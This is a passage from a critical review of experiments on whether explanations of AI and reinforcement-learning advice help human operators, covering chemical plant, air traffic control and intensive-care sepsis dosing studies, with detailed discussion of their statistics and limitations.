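Abbas and colleagues instead print a formula in which "understanding" equals demand minus supply. This omits the ratings of understanding and reverses the signs of demand and supply. Suppose a participant's ratings sum to 15 for demand, 16 for supply and 12 for understanding, and the panel then reduces demand to 9. The standard score rises from 13 to 19, but the printed formula's score falls from −1 to −7. If the researchers used the printed formula, the panel group's lower SART scores could mean better awareness.

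The mistake may appear only in the published text. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference on any of the ten ratings, so SART provides little evidence of a change in either direction. The public dataset includes the separate ratings, so others can recalculate the score.

The drop is clearer on SPAM, where the panel group scored significantly lower overall and on monitoring and intervention, but not on planning. However, the two groups answered different questions, which *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) lists. Participants without the panel had to say which alarm they should check first and why a particular alarm had gone off, while those with the panel had to say what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear. The panel group also got its first question as early as the second minute, compared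 with about the sixth for the other group.

Only the last question, which asked what would change after the participant's action, was the same for everyone. If the intervention score comes from this question, as seems likely, different wording cannot explain the whole drop, although different timing still might. Mietkiewicz and colleagues think that people relied too heavily on the panel, while those who worked through the full procedures came to understand the situation better. This is plausible, because people with the panel looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures during critical alarms. A trade-off between speed and situation awareness is a reasonable hypothesis, but this experiment does not establish it.

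### Ratings of explainability and trust

Participants who rated the AI as more explainable also had higher SPAM scores. Those who trusted it more reacted faster and had a lower pulse and skin conductance. People whose settings stayed closer to the agent's values recovered the plant faster and rated the AI as more helpful.

Abbas and colleagues write that explainability "yields increased situational awareness", but the correlation could have arisen in other ways. Participants rated the AI after the last scenario, so those who had coped well may have thought better of it for that reason. Those who knew more about control rooms tended to use the suggestions more and rate the AI's benefits higher, so prior knowledge may have improved both their ratings and their performance. Performing poorly may also have made it harder to keep up with the agent's values, because the agent recalculates its advice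 as the plant changes.

The sample is also too small for precise estimates, since only 25 people had the panel to rate. The paper displays correlations above 0.4. With 25 people, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.69, and a search through dozens of variables will turn up some correlations of this size by chance. Abbas and colleagues apply a stricter threshold of p < 0.0019, which corrects for 26 tests, but even 26 variables form 325 pairs. They also describe the test as a two-sample t-test, which compares averages rather than testing correlations. They list the link between trust and reaction time as passing the threshold, but not the link between explainability and situation awareness.

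In one pair of participants, reported trust did not match reliance. One participant ignored the agent's advice, followed the written procedures and failed, yet reported more trust in the agent than the other, who had followed it closely. Abbas and colleagues suspect the first participant believed the advice would have worked. In another pair, the participant who followed the agent's values less closely recovered faster.

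### Separating the explanation from the advice

The experiment cannot show whether the explanation helped. Participants without the panel lacked the early warning, the diagnosis, the shortened procedure and the exact setting, so any of these could have produced the differences. A student told only to switch to manual control and set the flow to 5.6 might have been just as fast. Testing this would require a third group that received the same advice at the same moment, but no named fault or consequences. The experiment also included no explanation of the RL agent, so researchers would have to add one to test its effect.

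The experiment also does not measure appropriate reliance. The researchers treated the agent's settings as optimal and do not describe deliberately including any bad ones. Following the agent therefore always counted as good performance, and it is unknown whether the students would have noticed a dangerous value.

Many participants hardly used the panel, so the comparison may understate what it could do. In the lessons paper, Amazu and colleagues report that many preferred the written procedures, while others turned to the AI only when they were short of time. Several did not notice a suggestion at first. The panel and the procedures contained much of the same information, and people who tried to follow both sometimes thought that they conflicted and stopped using the AI. Participants also often forgot to press the button that acknowledged a suggestion, so the number of acknowledgements is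 a poor measure of reliance. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compares all four groups and reports that people with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated the support from their procedures slightly higher on average than the other groups did, including the group with the panel.

The lessons paper recommends hiding suggestions until the operator asks for them and encouraging operators to use their own judgement first. This might protect situation awareness. It would also let researchers record what operators planned to do before seeing the advice, which the usual measures of appropriate reliance require. But operators could lose the early warning, which may account for much of the gain in speed.

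The team has since focused more on predicting operators' mistakes. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) study how well operators' behaviour predicts correct responses to alarms. Abbas and colleagues trained a model on the simulator's logs to predict when a participant would fail. They report 95.8 percent accuracy in the scenario with the most alarms, though they do not describe testing the model on new people. They propose that the system could offer to take over when it expects the operator to fail. The operator would then have to judge that prediction as well as the agent's advice, probably with even less time.

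## Controlled experiments on air traffic control

MAHALO, a European research project on AI for air traffic control, ran its experiment with professional controllers. Unlike the chemical plant experiment, it gave participants the same advice with and without an explanation. It also varied conformance, which is how closely the advice matched each controller's own solution.

*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, which presents the project's first results, nicknames four types of AI according to whether they do what the controller would do and whether the controller understands why. A "Perfect AI" does what the controller would do for reasons the controller understands, while a "Confusing AI" does the same for unclear reasons. A "Peculiar AI" does something strange for clear reasons, and a "Stupid AI" does something strange for no apparent reason. On this view, explanations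 should help most when the advice is unfamiliar, because controllers have little need for an explanation of a turn they already planned to order.

### Where MAHALO's advice came from

Westin, Borst and colleagues describe the main experiment, from 2022, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They excluded two of the 34 participants because of faulty data, leaving 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The controllers in Italy had about 21 years of experience on average, and those in Sweden had 16.5.

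Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without help, in six traffic scenarios that came up six times each. The scenarios had up to 22 aircraft, two of which were on course to meet at the same altitude. The researchers rotated the map so that controllers would not recognise the traffic. Four to six weeks later, the controllers came back for the experiment itself. An automated agent now managed the routine traffic and recommended a new heading for one of the two aircraft in conflict. Its advice came in three versions:

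- personal advice, which imitated the controller's own earlier solutions
- group advice, which imitated the solutions of the controllers as a group
- optimised advice, which ignored what controllers had done and aimed to keep aircraft apart with little detour

The researchers had planned to train a neural network on each controller's solutions. The network would take an image of the conflict and output one of 16 answers, such as turning aircraft A right by 11 to 15 degrees. Each controller had provided too few solutions to train a network reliably, so the researchers looked for consistent patterns in them and built the 34 personal models by hand. Only the group advice came from a trained network. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which funded the project, describes the whole system as machine learning models trained on controllers' performance, strategies and physiological data, which is misleading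 about the personal advice.

RL contributed only to the optimised advice, and only indirectly. The heading came from a fixed formula that treats aircraft like electric charges, so that other aircraft repel the one being steered and its destination attracts it. A Q-learning agent adjusted the formula's main settings: how much distance to keep and how far ahead to look for conflicts. Explaining the agent's actions to a controller would therefore have meant explaining why it chose those two values.

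### What the controllers saw

The simplest display showed only a line for the recommended heading. The second added a diagram of safe headings, and the third added text giving the distance at which the two aircraft would pass each other.

The diagram is easiest to understand through the condition it represents. Aircraft A, with position p_A and velocity v_A, will come too close to aircraft B if, at some future time t,

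|(p_A − p_B) + (v_A − v_B)t| < 5 nautical miles

The expression on the left is the distance between the aircraft after time t if neither turns. Hermans explains how to draw this condition. The velocities relative to B that would bring A within 5 miles form a wedge. Adding B's own velocity shifts the wedge so that it covers the velocities of A that lead to a conflict. The software then removes speeds that the aircraft cannot fly, which leaves a ring with a forbidden zone across it. Any heading outside the zone is safe. MAHALO coloured the forbidden zones red.

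The displays usefully showed the result of a turn, but they did not explain why any of the three models chose it. The diagram depended only on the traffic, so it would have looked the same whichever model had produced the advice. The text gave the distance the advice aimed for, but not why the Q-learning agent chose that distance.

### Different advice won in Italy and Sweden

Each controller completed 18 runs, which covered all nine combinations of advice and display in two of the scenarios. In one, the aircraft crossed at an angle of 68 degrees, and in the other at 134 degrees. Controllers could carry out the advisory as given, "nudge" the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude. Only the Swedish controllers could reject an advisory outright. After the controllers responded to an advisory, the simulator paused while they rated their agreement with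 it, its similarity to their own solution, and how well they understood it. They rated their workload at the end of each run.

| Site and crossing angle | Distance the optimised advice aimed for | Advice with higher agreement | What controllers typically did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 miles | Optimised | Accepted optimised advice as given, nudged the rest |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 miles | Depended on the display | No significant difference |
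| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised | Accepted personal advice as given, often changed the rest |
| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 miles | Personal and group | Accepted personal and group advice as given, often changed optimised advice |

The type of advice clearly mattered, but personal advice did not always do better. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as more similar to their own solution than the personal advice, which was modelled on their own solutions. They also changed the optimised advice less. Their final distance differed from the advised one by an average of 0.54 miles, compared with 1.62 miles for personal advice.

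The personal models are the most likely cause. Each was built from a controller's six solutions to the same conflict, but most controllers varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how much distance they left. A model may therefore represent a preference the controller does not have. Advice designed to be conformal may not seem so to the controller, and only the controller's rating and later changes to the advice can show whether it is conformal.

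The optimised advice also differed greatly between the two countries because the researchers had given the agent different settings to choose from. In Italy it came about 20 seconds into the scenario and involved a turn of around 15 degrees. In Sweden it came after 96 to 114 seconds, with a target of more than twice the required separation. Italian controllers may have liked the optimised advice simply because it came early and required only a small turn. The three kinds of advice differed in timing, aircraft, direction, angle and distance all at once, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered most.

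Swedish controllers behaved more as the researchers had expected. In the 68-degree conflict they responded significantly faster to personal advice than to group advice. They changed the distance by an average of 0.70 miles for personal advice, 1.45 for group advice and 2.02 for optimised advice, although no two averages differed significantly. Workload depended on the kind of advice only in the Italian 134-degree conflict. It rose as conformance fell, but the result was borderline (p = 0.044) and no two kinds of advice differed significantly.

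An earlier project, MUFASA, created conformal advice more simply. According to Westin and colleagues, it replayed 16 controllers' own earlier solutions to them, disguised as advice from a machine. Controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice, agreed with it more and responded to it faster. MUFASA is better evidence for the value of conformance than MAHALO, because its advice certainly matched something the controller had once done. However, a replay is useless outside an experiment, since it requires the controller to have solved the conflict already.

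### Why the displays made little difference

Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond more favourably when they saw more information. Transparency had no significant overall effect on any measure, and responses were slightly less favourable with more information. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, agreement with group advice rose as the display became more detailed, while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell. This interaction is hard to interpret, and with dozens of tests in the analysis, two or three significant results would be expected by chance.

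The researchers think the displays made it easier for controllers to notice that they disagreed with the advice. Controllers differ in how much distance they like to leave between aircraft. Someone who prefers 10 miles may accept a line on the screen, but object on reading that the aircraft will pass 6.6 miles apart. To examine this, Westin and colleagues divided the controllers at each site into those whose usual distance was close to the optimised advice and those further from it.

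The results mostly fit this account. In the Italian 134-degree conflict with the most detailed display, half of the controllers with similar preferences left the advised distance unchanged, while the median change among the others was 2.57 miles. In the 68-degree conflict, when the display showed only the heading line, the Italian controllers with different preferences agreed with the optimised advice more than those with similar preferences did. With the text, those with similar preferences agreed more, but the difference was not significant. The controllers with different preferences may have agreed with the heading-line advice without working out its consequences.

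These subgroups had only nine people each in Italy and seven in Sweden. Comparing them on seven measures, with three displays and in four conflicts, makes up to 84 comparisons. About four of these would be significant by chance, and the researchers found 11. The idea is plausible, but it needs an experiment designed to test it.

A drop in acceptance may mean that an explanation has worked. Westin and colleagues draw this conclusion and argue that transparency should help people judge if a solution suits the situation, whether or not they accept it. Their experiment could not show whether the controllers decided well, because all three kinds of advice aimed for safe separation. A controller who changed 6.6 miles to 10 was expressing a preference, not correcting an error.

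The displays also had little room to improve understanding. Even with only the heading line, the middle half of Swedish ratings for personal advice lay between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale. Experienced controllers can see why one of two crossing aircraft should turn. They had also seen each conflict six times before the experiment and saw it nine more times during it, so they could learn less and less from a diagram. For understanding, acceptance and similarity, the researchers also compared all nine combinations in a single test, which cannot separate the effect of the display from that of the advice. The claim that transparency had no effect is therefore weakest for understanding, the measure it was most likely to improve.

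It is also unclear how much attention controllers paid to the diagram. MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed*, a news item on the Swedish sessions, mentions eye-tracking equipment, but the seven measures that Westin and colleagues report do not include eye movements.

### Training an RL agent to conform

MAHALO's conformal advice did not come from RL, but designers can make an RL agent conform in at least two ways. In a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Hermans tried both on simulated conflicts between two aircraft. Part of MAHALO came from the same research group.

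An agent can learn from demonstrations before it practises alone. Hermans used demonstrations from the same charge-based formula that MAHALO tuned, altered so that it acted late and only in steps of 5 degrees. In one conflict, the formula made six turns of 5 degrees, and the agent copied these after learning from the demonstrations. After practising alone, the agent made two turns of 10 degrees and one of 5, and its total reward was 60.5, compared with the formula's 47.8. Many controllers would welcome fewer instructions, but the example shows that an agent trained to maximise reward can drift away from the style of the people it first imitated.

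The other way is to reward the agent directly for following the preferred style. Some controllers steer an aircraft in front of the crossing traffic although passing behind it would be shorter. Hermans added a bonus of 40 to the agent's reward when the aircraft passed on the preferred side. The designer has to know the preference and state it exactly, which would be difficult when controllers are as inconsistent as most of those in MAHALO.

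Hermans notes a drawback of conformance, which is that an agent that emulates people may repeat their errors. A perfectly conformal agent would get excellent ratings but make the same mistakes as its supervisor, who would struggle to notice them.

The thesis also used reward decomposition to check what an agent had learned, displaying the reward the agent expected from each component. Its four case studies are all computer experiments, so neither the display nor the agents were tested on people. One case study suggests that the display could mislead controllers. The component for getting too close to another aircraft could only reduce the agent's reward, yet 40 seconds into one conflict the display showed a positive expected reward for it. A designer can recognise this as an error in learning, but a controller might reasonably conclude that the agent treats a near miss as desirable.

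### A heat map and a storyboard

ARTIMATION, another European project, gave controllers fuller explanations than MAHALO did. Its advice came from a genetic algorithm, a search method that has no policy, rewards or Q-values. The algorithm starts with many candidate solutions, each a set of routes for all the aircraft in the conflict. It scores them by how long any conflict lasts, how long the routes are and how many instructions the controller would have to give. It then keeps mostly the best candidates, alters and combines them, and repeats this for many generations.

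In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024), Hurter, Degas and colleagues compared three displays of the algorithm's solution. The "black box" showed only the recommended solution. The heat map added the routes the algorithm had tried, with green areas where an aircraft could safely go and red areas where it would come into conflict. It also showed controllers how long they could wait before turning an aircraft. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, sometimes with a less efficient alternative, and what the controller would have to do if they delayed.

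ARTIMATION's "black box" condition drew the new routes, numbered the instructions in order and displayed the smallest distance between the aircraft, which MAHALO showed only in its most detailed display. Together these amount to a forecast, which many researchers would count as an explanation. ARTIMATION therefore compared a forecast alone with a forecast plus additional information, and had no condition that gave only advice.

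The experiment took place in Toulouse with 21 participants. Eleven were experts, mostly instructors who had worked as controllers, and ten were students about to start in a control centre. (The paper's abstract swaps the two numbers.) For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one of the displays for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they wanted to use and filled in a questionnaire.

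Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022), in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, had already published results for nine experts. These are some of their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Solution only | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is clear and understandable | 3.67 | 3.22 | 2.56 |
| I understand why the solution was generated (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
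| I felt confident when using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| The tool improved my situation awareness | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| I would like to use this tool in the future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |

The second row is the strongest evidence against the explanations. The heat map and the storyboard were meant to show why the algorithm had chosen its solution, but in hard conflicts the experts thought they understood its choice no better with them than without them.

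The 2022 paper nevertheless concludes that explanations increase trust and situation awareness, but the evidence is very weak. The heat map scored higher on confidence by a total of three rating points across all nine people, and the storyboard scored higher on situation awareness by two. The paper reports no significance test for either difference. In the analysis of all 21 participants, trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

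Preferences were much clearer. Eight of the nine experts in the 2022 paper and all 11 in the 2024 paper chose the plain solution. In the full sample, participants found it significantly more acceptable than the heat map or the storyboard. The students' ratings alone did not differ significantly between displays. When asked which display they would want to use in future, six students chose the plain solution, three the heat map and one the storyboard, although many praised the heat map's looks.

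### What put the experts off

The experts' main objection was that the displays would take too long to understand. One said that "ATCOs [air traffic controllers] have one second to understand the proposal by a tool". In the experiment they had at least 30 seconds and no other tasks, so they were judging how the displays would work on a busy shift, which the experiment did not test. Their judgement still deserves weight because they know such shifts well.

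Some complaints were more about how the heat map was drawn than about the idea of showing alternatives. The coloured areas overlapped and hid other traffic. The map also used red for routes that nobody had proposed, although controllers are used to red meaning that they must act at once. A better design could fix both problems, so the results do not rule out every display of alternatives.

A redesign would not fix other complaints. Experienced controllers sometimes move several aircraft a little so that no single flight bears the whole delay, while the algorithm tended to move as few as possible. A heat map of the routes it had tried could not show this difference in aims. Experts tended to compare the advice with their own solution and assume that their own was better. Students treated the two more equally and were more likely to doubt their own plan when the advice differed. Hurter and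 colleagues suggest that conformance may matter for safety as well as acceptance, because a controller who stops to reconsider can fall behind the traffic.

This fits MAHALO's results. In both experiments, professionals seem to have judged advice mainly by how closely it resembled their own plan, and additional information gave them more to read and compare. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found explanations particularly valuable when controllers had to document a decision or when the advice clashed with their own judgement, and often unnecessary when the advice matched their expectations.

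Most participants thought the algorithm's advice was little use for conflicts between two aircraft, which controllers solve easily, but might help with three or more. Yet they considered the heat map and the storyboard less suitable for complicated conflicts, where they would take longest to read. Many thought these displays would be more useful in training, where there is time to discuss why one solution is better than another. Two participants warned that trainees who used such tools too early might copy the algorithm's strategy before developing their own.

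### Brain activity with and without the heat map

Cartocci and colleagues judged the heat map far more favourably, reporting that it reduced workload and made participants more willing to use the system. Their paper is a new analysis of data from the ARTIMATION sessions, so it does not count as a replication. It describes the same 11 experts and ten students, the same genetic algorithm and the same displays except the storyboard, and it refers readers to the project's public datasets.

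The researchers estimated workload from electrodes on the scalp. Slow theta waves at the front of the head tend to increase with mental effort, and faster alpha waves towards the back tend to decrease, so they used a ratio:

workload = theta activity at the front / alpha activity at the back

This ratio was significantly lower with the heat map (p = 0.034). The effect was small and similar for experts and students. The display accounted for 1.6 percent of the total variation in the ratio, while differences between people accounted for more than 90 percent. Participants may have thought less because the heat map made the solution obvious, or because they gave up trying to read it. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measures of speed, accuracy or errors, which could have distinguished these two explanations.

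A second measure compared alpha activity on the left and right sides of the forehead, which some researchers interpret as a sign of wanting to approach or avoid something. It favoured the heat map, but not significantly (p = 0.070). The 2024 paper used the same measure and found that experts' results favoured the storyboard, the display whose interface they had rated lowest. The paper explains this mismatch by suggesting that the brain signal reflects an instinctive reaction and the questionnaire a considered one. None of these differences was significant, so they may be due to chance. Even if they are real, the considered opinion seems more relevant for a tool that people would use for years.

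The finding on willingness to use the system is harder to accept. It combines answers on whether participants would like to use the tool in future and whether they liked the interface. The 2024 paper combined answers to the same two questions from the same number of people and found the plain solution significantly more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033). Cartocci and colleagues report a significant difference in the opposite direction (p = 0.048).

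The later paper probably reports the effect in the wrong direction. On these two questions together, the nine experts from 2022 gave the plain solution an average of 3.50 and the heat map 2.50. If they were among the 21 participants, as seems likely, the other 12 would have had to prefer the heat map by more than 0.75 points on average for the whole group to favor it. The 2024 paper found no significant preference among the students. Cartocci and colleagues also found no significant difference between experts and students in how the heat map affected them, which would be surprising if the two groups had responded in strongly opposite ways. Anyone could check the direction of the effect with the public data.

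Both papers report that students were more positive than experts about the system as a whole. Studies that use students as stand-ins for experts may therefore greatly overestimate how much the people who would have to use a tool will like it.

### Three explanations of trained RL agents

Hamm tested three kinds of explanation for agents trained with RL to steer aircraft directly in a simulation environment called BlueSky-Gym. In ARTIMATION, by contrast, the advice involved no RL, and in MAHALO an RL agent only tuned a formula.

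The first explanation was a saliency map that used SHAP to highlight the aircraft that most influenced the agent's decision. The second was a map of the agent's actions across many situations. The third required a different agent, made up of several specialised "experts". Readable rules select which expert is active, so the display can show whether the agent is following its route or avoiding traffic. Because the rules are part of the agent, this explanation does not rely on approximation. It shows a controller the agent's current goal, but not why the agent turned left rather than right to pursue it.

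The 26 participants understood the agents 19 to 61 percent better with explanations, depending on the task. These are large gains with real RL agents, which neither MAHALO nor ARTIMATION found. The wide range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the question, as it did in the experiments with games.

Trust rose by 0.22 on a five-point scale, about a twentieth of the scale's range. We can conclude little from such a small change, and whether the increase was desirable depends on how well the agents flew. Average satisfaction was between 0.44 and 0.63. These values are too low for a scale from 1 to 5, so they are presumably distances above the neutral midpoint, which would mean participants were mildly satisfied.

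Hamm calls the experiment an expert user study, but the abstract does not give the number of controllers among the 26 participants from industry and science. An engineer who works with aviation software may be an expert on agents but have no plan of their own for handling two converging aircraft. In Toulouse, even students who had almost finished controller training judged the displays differently from their instructors. The gains in understanding that Hamm found may well hold for controllers too, but an average over a mixed group cannot establish that.

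## Experiments with intensive care doctors

In MAHALO and ARTIMATION, the advice that controllers judged did not come directly from an RL agent. Researchers at Imperial College London have come closer to testing an agent's direct advice, in experiments with intensive care doctors. They first compared an RL agent's advice with and without an explanation, then used a simulated ward to see whether doctors would stop dangerous advice.

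### Sepsis dosing as a control task

Both experiments are about sepsis, in which blood pressure can fall so low that the organs do not get enough blood. Doctors respond mainly with intravenous fluids, which add volume to the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional procedure, which is to aim for an average arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluid until it no longer helps, and then start a vasopressor if the patient is still in shock. It adds that a single target does not suit every patient and the right balance between the two treatments is still disputed.

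This is a control task because each dose changes the patient's condition, which determines the right next dose. Mistakes can also build up. According to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a patient who has received too much fluid may later need diuretics to remove it before it injures the organs.

According to Festor and colleagues, doctors typically set a target for blood pressure or urine output and let the bedside nurse adjust the doses to reach it. RL agents for sepsis generally recommend doses rather than targets, so an explanation of why an agent chose 0.15 rather than 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline concerns a choice that many doctors leave to the nurse.

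### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

The best-known of these agents is the AI Clinician. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston. They used offline RL, in which an agent learns from the recorded results of other people's decisions, so the AI Clinician never tried out a dose on a patient.

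The researchers divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar cases, which became the agent's states. A new patient is assigned to the state whose average values are nearest to the patient's own. The agent chooses among 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. It receives a reward of 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

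By counting what happened in the records, the researchers estimated how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the agent would not recommend something doctors had hardly ever done. The value of an action is then:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here T is the probability of reaching state s′, R is the reward for getting there, and V is the value of following the policy from s′ onward. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

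Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of patients in some state who received a little vasopressor and little fluid moved to a milder state worth 70, and 40 percent moved to a worse one worth 20. Of those who received a lot of fluid and no vasopressor, only 30 percent moved to the milder state and the rest to the worse one. The first action is then worth 0.99 × (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20) = 49.5 and the second 34.7, so the policy should choose the first. Choosing it raises the value of the state, which changes the value of every action that leads there. The method, called policy iteration, starts with a random policy and alternates between calculating the values and choosing the best action in each state until the choices stop changing.

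The result fits in a table of at most 750 × 25 = 18,750 values, so the AI Clinician is tabular RL, not deep RL. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a deep counterpart, which uses a form of deep Q-network to choose between five levels of each treatment. The AI Clinician's table does not make its advice easy to understand. A doctor can look up the value of every dose in a state, but the state is an average over many patients and 48 variables, and has no name a doctor would recognise.

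The agent in this example could also learn that fluid is less effective than it is, if doctors gave more of it to patients who looked worse in ways the 48 variables did not capture. On records from 128 other intensive care units, the researchers estimated the AI Clinician's policy to be worth 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. This estimate relies on stretches of past treatment in which doctors happened to do what the agent would have recommended. Critics pointed out that a policy of never giving either drug also scored better than the doctors on such an estimate. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explained that the estimate judges the no-drug policy only by the healthiest patients. They argued that this problem does not affect the AI Clinician, which recommends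 vasopressors more often than doctors do. Their argument is reasonable, but the criticism shows that a policy can have a high estimated value without good evidence that it saves lives. The researchers also wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to be used as a medical device.

In their 2018 paper, Komorowski and colleagues called the agent's decisions clinically interpretable, based on a ranking of the variables that best predicted when it would recommend each drug. In their reply to critics, they agreed that this ranking does not explain the agent's decisions for an individual patient. The ranking is a global explanation, which describes the agent's behavior across patients, but a doctor needs a local explanation of the recommendation for the patient being treated.

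### Advice with and without feature importance

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested a local explanation on 86 doctors who worked in intensive care or had done so in the previous six months. Thirty-one were senior, and the median experience was 11 years. Each doctor saw 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose a dose of fluid and of vasopressor for the next hour. Depending on the patient, they saw one of four displays:

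- the patient's data alone
- the data and the doses that other doctors had given to patients in the same state
- the data and the AI Clinician's advice
- the data, the advice and an explanation

The researchers compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient when shown different displays. The doctors did not record a dose before they saw the advice. The table gives the average difference from the doses chosen by doctors who saw only the data, with vasopressor doses in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

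| Added information | Difference in fluid | p | Difference in vasopressor | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/h | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI advice | 90 ml/h | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI advice with explanation | 85 ml/h | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The AI's advice clearly affected the doctors, but the explanation had no noticeable further effect. The gap between 90 and 85 ml/h is tiny compared with the standard deviations of 83 and 60. The doctors took about 80 seconds per patient whatever they were shown, so the explanation did not slow them down either.

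The sizes of the differences are harder to interpret because they ignore direction. A dose 50 ml/h higher and one 50 ml/h lower both count as a difference of 50. Doctors disagree a lot about how to treat sepsis, so two groups would differ by some amount even if neither received advice. The 70 ml/h difference for other doctors' doses was far from statistically significant, which suggests that much of the 90 ml/h difference may also be ordinary disagreement.

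The explanation itself may be the main reason for the result. It listed five variables, chosen by how close the patient's values were to the averages for the patient's state. The researchers reasoned that the agent's advice applies best to a typical patient in that state. The list explains why the software put the patient in that state, but it does not explain the recommended dose. The ranking depends only on the patient's values and the state's averages, so the doctor would have seen the same five variables if the agent had recommended ten times as much vasopressor.

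Temperature might appear near the top of the list for a patient whose temperature was average, even if it had no bearing on the treatment. Some doctors said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. Doctors might have learned more from the variables furthest from the average, because these would have shown that the patient was unusual and the advice might not apply.

The doctors rated the explanations as not very useful, with an average of 2.22 out of 5 among trainees and 1.97 among seniors. These ratings did not predict how close a doctor's doses were to the AI's. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that doctors' own reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. Similarly, in the experiments with games and driving, people's ratings often had little to do with how much an explanation helped them. However, closeness to the AI's dose is an imperfect measure of influence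 because it doesn't account for what the doctor would have chosen without advice, so the study could have missed a real link between ratings and influence.

Doctors' attitudes to AI did not significantly predict how closely they followed it. The paper reports the same for experience, although the p-value for vasopressors was 0.047, just below the usual significance threshold. That correlation was only −0.086, so experience accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests.

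Doses varied more between doctors when the recommended dose was higher than they would normally give, and less when it was lower. Hospitals often hope that decision support will make treatment more consistent, but here it did so only when the recommended dose was lower than usual. This may be partly because doses cannot go below zero, so small doses have less room to vary.

This study comes closer than any other study with operators to passing the four tests of relevance set out at the start. The advice came from a trained RL agent, the participants were practising doctors, and they also received the same kind of advice without an explanation. Its weakness is the explanation, which described only part of how the agent works. The experiment also did not measure whether a change in dose was good for the patient, so it cannot show whether the doctors were right to move towards the AI's advice,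 or whether an explanation would have helped them notice a bad dose.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

Festor and colleagues tested how doctors respond to bad dosing advice by writing the AI's advice themselves. Each of the 38 intensive care doctors saw six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin they could examine, a working monitor and a paper chart. A researcher played the nurse. The doctors chose their doses, rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. Then they saw the AI's advice on a large screen, answered the same questions again, and said whether they would stop a machine from giving the advised doses.

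Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which made 152 safe and 76 unsafe cases. The first recommendation was always safe, so that the doctors would have some trust in the system. They believed the advice came from an AI that had done well in tests on past patients, and learned only afterwards that this was untrue. In one unsafe case, the advice was to sharply increase vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose heart valves were infected and leaking.

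| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctors wanted a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Doctors would stop it or wanted another opinion | Not reported | 92% |

The doctors could clearly tell safe advice from unsafe advice, but they would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead. The paper's abstract reports that 92 percent rejected unsafe advice and 29 percent rejected safe advice. The 92 percent includes doctors who only asked for another opinion, but the 29 percent does not. Counting these requests for safe advice too would raise its figure to somewhere between 36 and 65 percent. Many requests also had little to do with the AI, since doctors asked for another opinion in 40 percent of cases before seeing any advice. It is fairer to compare the 29 percent with the 83 percent of unsafe recommendations that doctors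 would have stopped.

Stopping safe advice is not necessarily an error, because a doctor may prefer another treatment. But it affects how useful this safeguard would be in practice, where most advice would presumably be safe. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 8 of the unsafe recommendations and 287 of the safe ones. Only about 3 percent of their interventions would prevent a dangerous dose. Doctors who intervened that often might tire of it and become less careful with the few unsafe recommendations.

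The unsafe doses were also extreme, so doctors would probably catch fewer ordinary mistakes. The errors may have been mostly in the vasopressor dose. Among the 19 doctors with eye-tracking data, final vasopressor doses differed from the advice by 0.30 on average in unsafe cases and 0.04 in safe ones. For fluid, the differences were 155 and 171 ml/h, so the amount of fluid recommended in unsafe cases does not seem to have been unusual.

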